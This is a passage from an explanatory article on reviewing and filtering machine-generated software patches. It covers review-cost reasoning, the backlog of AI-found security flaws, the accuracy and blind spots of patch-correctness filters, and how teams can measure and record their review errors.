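| No filter | 174 | 19.6 | 8.9 | −76 | 219 |
| Abstention | 39 | 8.2 | 4.8 | 2 | 125 |
| And a "yes" verdict | 33 | 9.6 | 3.4 | 15 | 158 |
| And top quarter | 25 | 8.8 | 2.9 | 19 | 150 |
| And top tenth | 12 | 6.4 | 1.9 | 20 | 115 |

If a good patch is worth the effort of 5 reviews, the strictest setting is slightly better than the others. Using no filter becomes the best option when a good patch is worth about 14 reviews, so a team that values one at 20 would do best to read everything. The first two rows slightly overstate how much the team has to read, because some attempts ended without a patch.

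The same reasoning shows which patches need a person. Let q be the probability that a patch is valid after all the automatic checks. A valid patch brings a benefit B, releasing an invalid one does harm H, and a review costs c. If the reviewer makes no mistakes, the three choices have these average values:

| Choice | Average value |
|---|---|
| Release without reading | qB − (1 − q)H |
| Have a person read it | qB − c |
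| Discard | 0 |

Reading the patch is best when qB and (1 − q)H both exceed c. If a review takes 1 hour, a valid patch saves 10 hours and an invalid one wastes 100, a person should read every patch with q between 10% and 99%. The team should discard patches below 10% and can release those above 99% unread. For a security patch, H might be so large that no realistic score justifies releasing it unread.

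The team can use the same lower limit to decide which bugs the agent should skip. If the expected q for a bug is under 10% before the agent starts, a patch for it probably won't be worth the time it takes to review. But the team has to estimate q from its own records of similar patches, because a model's confidence score may be badly calibrated.

People will also read only a limited number of patches. *Trust Enhancement Issues in Program Repair* (2021) describes a survey in which 72% of participants preferred to review no more than five patches per bug.

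### The backlog of AI-found flaws

Maintainers' time already limits how quickly security flaws get fixed. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected partners its Claude Mythos model to search important software for flaws. Anthropic also reports flaws to open-source projects itself and lists them in a public ledger. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported that only 217 of these had been fixed after seven months.

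The figure comes from the security firm VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which compares the 217 fixes with 37,966 findings, nearly 12,000 of them added since September, when the ledger gained only 15 fixes. That comparison is too harsh, because the larger number counts everything the model flagged, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). The ledger had 7,349 entries on 2 November, with 5,087 marked as disclosed. It also leaves out fixes that partners make in their own software, according to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026).

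The ledger may also record fixes later than the projects make them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that the number of confirmed fixes had risen to 629 by 30 November. Most of the disclosed flaws still had no recorded fix.

Maintainers have to decide which reports are real. Anthropic's outside reviewers confirmed 94.2% of the 6,376 findings they examined, but the maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, according to VulnCheck. eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* reports that earlier in the project, some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to respond.

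The ledger doesn't record how long maintainers spend on each flaw, so we can't tell from it how much of the delay comes from writing fixes and how much from reviewing them. A generated patch helps with writing fixes but adds to the reviewing. At the success rate in Google's study before filtering, a maintainer would read about nine patches for every good one.

### How an accurate filter can lose fixes

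A filter can be right about most patches and still throw away the useful ones. Song and Oh (2025), in *Enhancing APR with PRISM*, collected ranked lists of patches that ten repair tools had produced for Java bugs. Each filter removed the patches it judged invalid, and the highest-ranked survivor became the tool's first choice. Before filtering, the first choice was correct in 176 cases. (The same bug can count once for each tool.)

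| Filter | Verdicts that were right | Valid patches kept (of 589) | Invalid patches kept (of 1,348) | Correct first choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 589 | 1,348 | 176 |
| PATCH-SIM, which compares execution traces | 32% | 392 | 1,125 | 127 |
| ODS, a classifier trained on code features | 64% | 160 | 277 | 58 |
| Hand-written rules | 62% | 555 | 707 | 174 |
| PRISM | 47% | 582 | 1,019 | 185 |

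The second column follows from the next two. ODS has the highest accuracy but discards the most valid patches. About 70% of the patches were invalid, so a filter that rejected every patch would be right 70% of the time and fix nothing. Precision doesn't show the loss of valid patches either, because 37% of the patches ODS kept were valid, almost the same as PRISM's 36%. But PRISM kept 582 valid patches, and ODS kept only 160.

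Many bugs have only one valid candidate patch, so a single false rejection can lose the fix. Losing one valid patch hardly matters if several rank near the top of the list. Rejecting invalid patches may also achieve little if the tool has no valid patch to replace them. Wu and colleagues point out that Opad, the crash checker, rejected most invalid patches in its original evaluation but led to only one more correct repair when its developers built it into a repair tool.

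PRISM is designed to assess a patch by what it does to the program instead of how the edit looks. Two patches in the study make the same change, from `!= null` to `== null`. In one program, the old code returned early if the data existed and crashed if the data was missing, so reversing the condition fixes the bug. In the other, the old code read a value only if the object existed, so reversing the condition makes it read from a missing object and crash. ODS rejected both patches because the edits look alike.

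PRISM uses static analysis to look for 66 kinds of change, such as a new null pointer crash or a function that now always returns the same value. It then learns a logical rule from labelled training patches, searching for one that rejects as many of the invalid patches as possible while accepting at least 90% of the valid ones.

Song and Oh chose the 90% limit by experiment, taking the value that filtered out the most patches without reducing the number of fixes. If they used the same bugs for this and for the final test, the result somewhat overstates PRISM's performance. PRISM also saved little reading. Across the cases where a tool had at least one correct patch, developers would have to read 537 patches to reach the first correct one in each case, compared with 609 without a filter. The hand-written rules cut this to 286, but they discarded every correct patch in 13 of the 213 cases.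 A team with very little reviewing time might reasonably prefer the rules.

### When the patches come from a new author

Like the model judges in Li's study, filters can become less accurate when the patches come from a different author. Williams and colleagues tested five filters on patches from ten older repair tools and on patches from RepairLLaMA, a language model trained for repair. LLM4PatchCorrect, which uses a language model to classify patches, accepted 45% of the valid patches from the older tools and 13% of the invalid ones, so acceptance multiplied the odds that a patch was valid by 3.5. On RepairLLaMA's patches it accepted 37% and 23%, which multiplied the odds by only 1.6. For Invalidator, which runs the program, the multiplier fell from 1.4 to 1.0, meaning its verdicts on RepairLLaMA's patches gave no information about whether they were valid.

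The researchers also compared the filters with a developer who picks patches at random. If K of N patches are valid and the developer reads n of them, then:

**probability of finding a valid patch = 1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)**

Here C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n patches from N. With 2 valid patches among 10, reading 6 gives an 87% chance of finding at least one valid patch, and reading 8 gives 98%. If a filter keeps both valid patches and 3 invalid ones, the developer has to read at most 4 to find a valid one. But if a filter rejects both valid patches, the developer has to go back to the full list.

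This happened often. LLM4PatchCorrect rejected every valid patch for 21 of the 45 bugs that had at least one. For 71% to 96% of the bugs, depending on the filter, reading patches at random until the chance of finding a valid one reached 95% took no more effort than using the filter. The comparison is a little unfair to the filters, because it assumes that the developer reads every invalid patch the filter let through before reaching a valid one. The result also reflects how short the lists of patches were. For more than half of the bugs, reading three random patches was enough for an 85% chance of finding a valid one.

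Yang and colleagues found a similar loss with their 1,988 PraPR patches. They tested three checkers that rank patches by similarity to the original code, and labelled as many top-ranked patches valid as there were valid patches in total. On patches from 21 older tools, the checkers found 42% to 45% of the valid ones. On the PraPR patches, they found 4, 4 and 5 of the 83 valid ones.

Part of this drop comes from the mix of patches, since valid ones were much rarer in the PraPR set. Picking at random would have found about 27% in the older set and 4% in the new one. But on a set with equal numbers of valid and invalid patches from PraPR and the older tools, the checkers found 44% to 49% of the valid ones, less than the half expected from a coin toss.

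### Measuring a team's own errors

To measure its errors, a team has to review patches it rejected as well as those it accepted. Suppose the automatic checks accept 60 of 200 patches and reject the other 140. People then read all 60 accepted patches and a random sample of 35 rejected ones.

| | Valid | Invalid | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 accepted patches | 42 | 12 | 6 |
| 35 sampled from the rejected | 3 | 30 | 2 |
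| Estimate for all 140 rejected | 12 | 120 | 8 |

The last row multiplies the sample by four. Excluding uncertain patches, the checks accepted 42 of about 54 valid patches, so recall r is 78%. They also accepted 12 of about 132 invalid patches, so f is 9%. Without the sample of rejected patches, the team would not know that the checks had probably rejected about 12 valid ones.

The uncertain patches need their own column. Precision is 70% if all six uncertain accepted patches are invalid and 80% if all six are valid. If a team counts them as all valid or all invalid without saying so, its reported precision will look more exact than it is. The uncertain group can be the largest, as it was in the PatchDiff study.

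Small samples also leave a wide margin of error. If the 35 rejected patches had included six valid ones instead of three, the estimated recall would fall to 64%. Similarly, a filter that misses 10% of invalid patches on average would still catch all 30 in a test about 4% of the time.

The team should measure the errors again when it changes the author model, the judge or the kind of bug. If it uses some patches to choose a threshold, it should measure the errors on patches for different bugs.

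### What to record

Wu and colleagues propose a five-part profile for each decision about a patch. The last column shows the completed profile for the faulty patch to the web shop's quantity box.

| Part | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Test origin and exposure | Who wrote each test and when, and what the author model saw of it | Two tests, written before the patch. The author model saw neither the tests nor their results |
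| Behaviour covered | Which inputs and features the tests reach | Orders for `l0` and `3`, but not for `-2` |
| Oracle | Where each expected result comes from | The customer's report for `l0`, and the old program for `3` |
| Execution | Program versions, commands, the result of every test, repeated runs, skips and timeouts | Both tests ran three times on the old and patched programs, with no skips |
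| Final judgment | Who decided, by what rule and on what evidence, with any disagreement | The maintainer rejected the patch because the shop showed no error. Negative quantities remain undecided |

The parts can't be combined into a single score, because a careful record of the test runs doesn't make up for an expected result that someone copied from the patch.

Wu and colleagues also want a record of how the patch was produced, including the number of candidates, the rule for choosing among them, and the time and computing used. A patch that passed on the first attempt is different evidence from the best of 40 candidates. Reports should also include, for each stage, how many patches entered and what happened to them, including any that a tool couldn't process. Williams and colleagues left one of their six tools out of most comparisons because it crashed on about half of the older tools'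 patches. Leaving those patches out of the results instead would have measured the tool on an easier set.

A team can add review time to the same record, noting for each stage the hours spent, the invalid patches it caught that earlier stages had missed, the valid patches it wrongly rejected and the cases it left uncertain. If following up on a second model judge takes people two hours a week and the judge has found no new faults in three months, the team can drop it or spend those hours sampling rejected patches. Nobody has yet tested whether keeping the full profile leads to better decisions, and Wu and colleagues haven't measured how consistently different people would fill it in.
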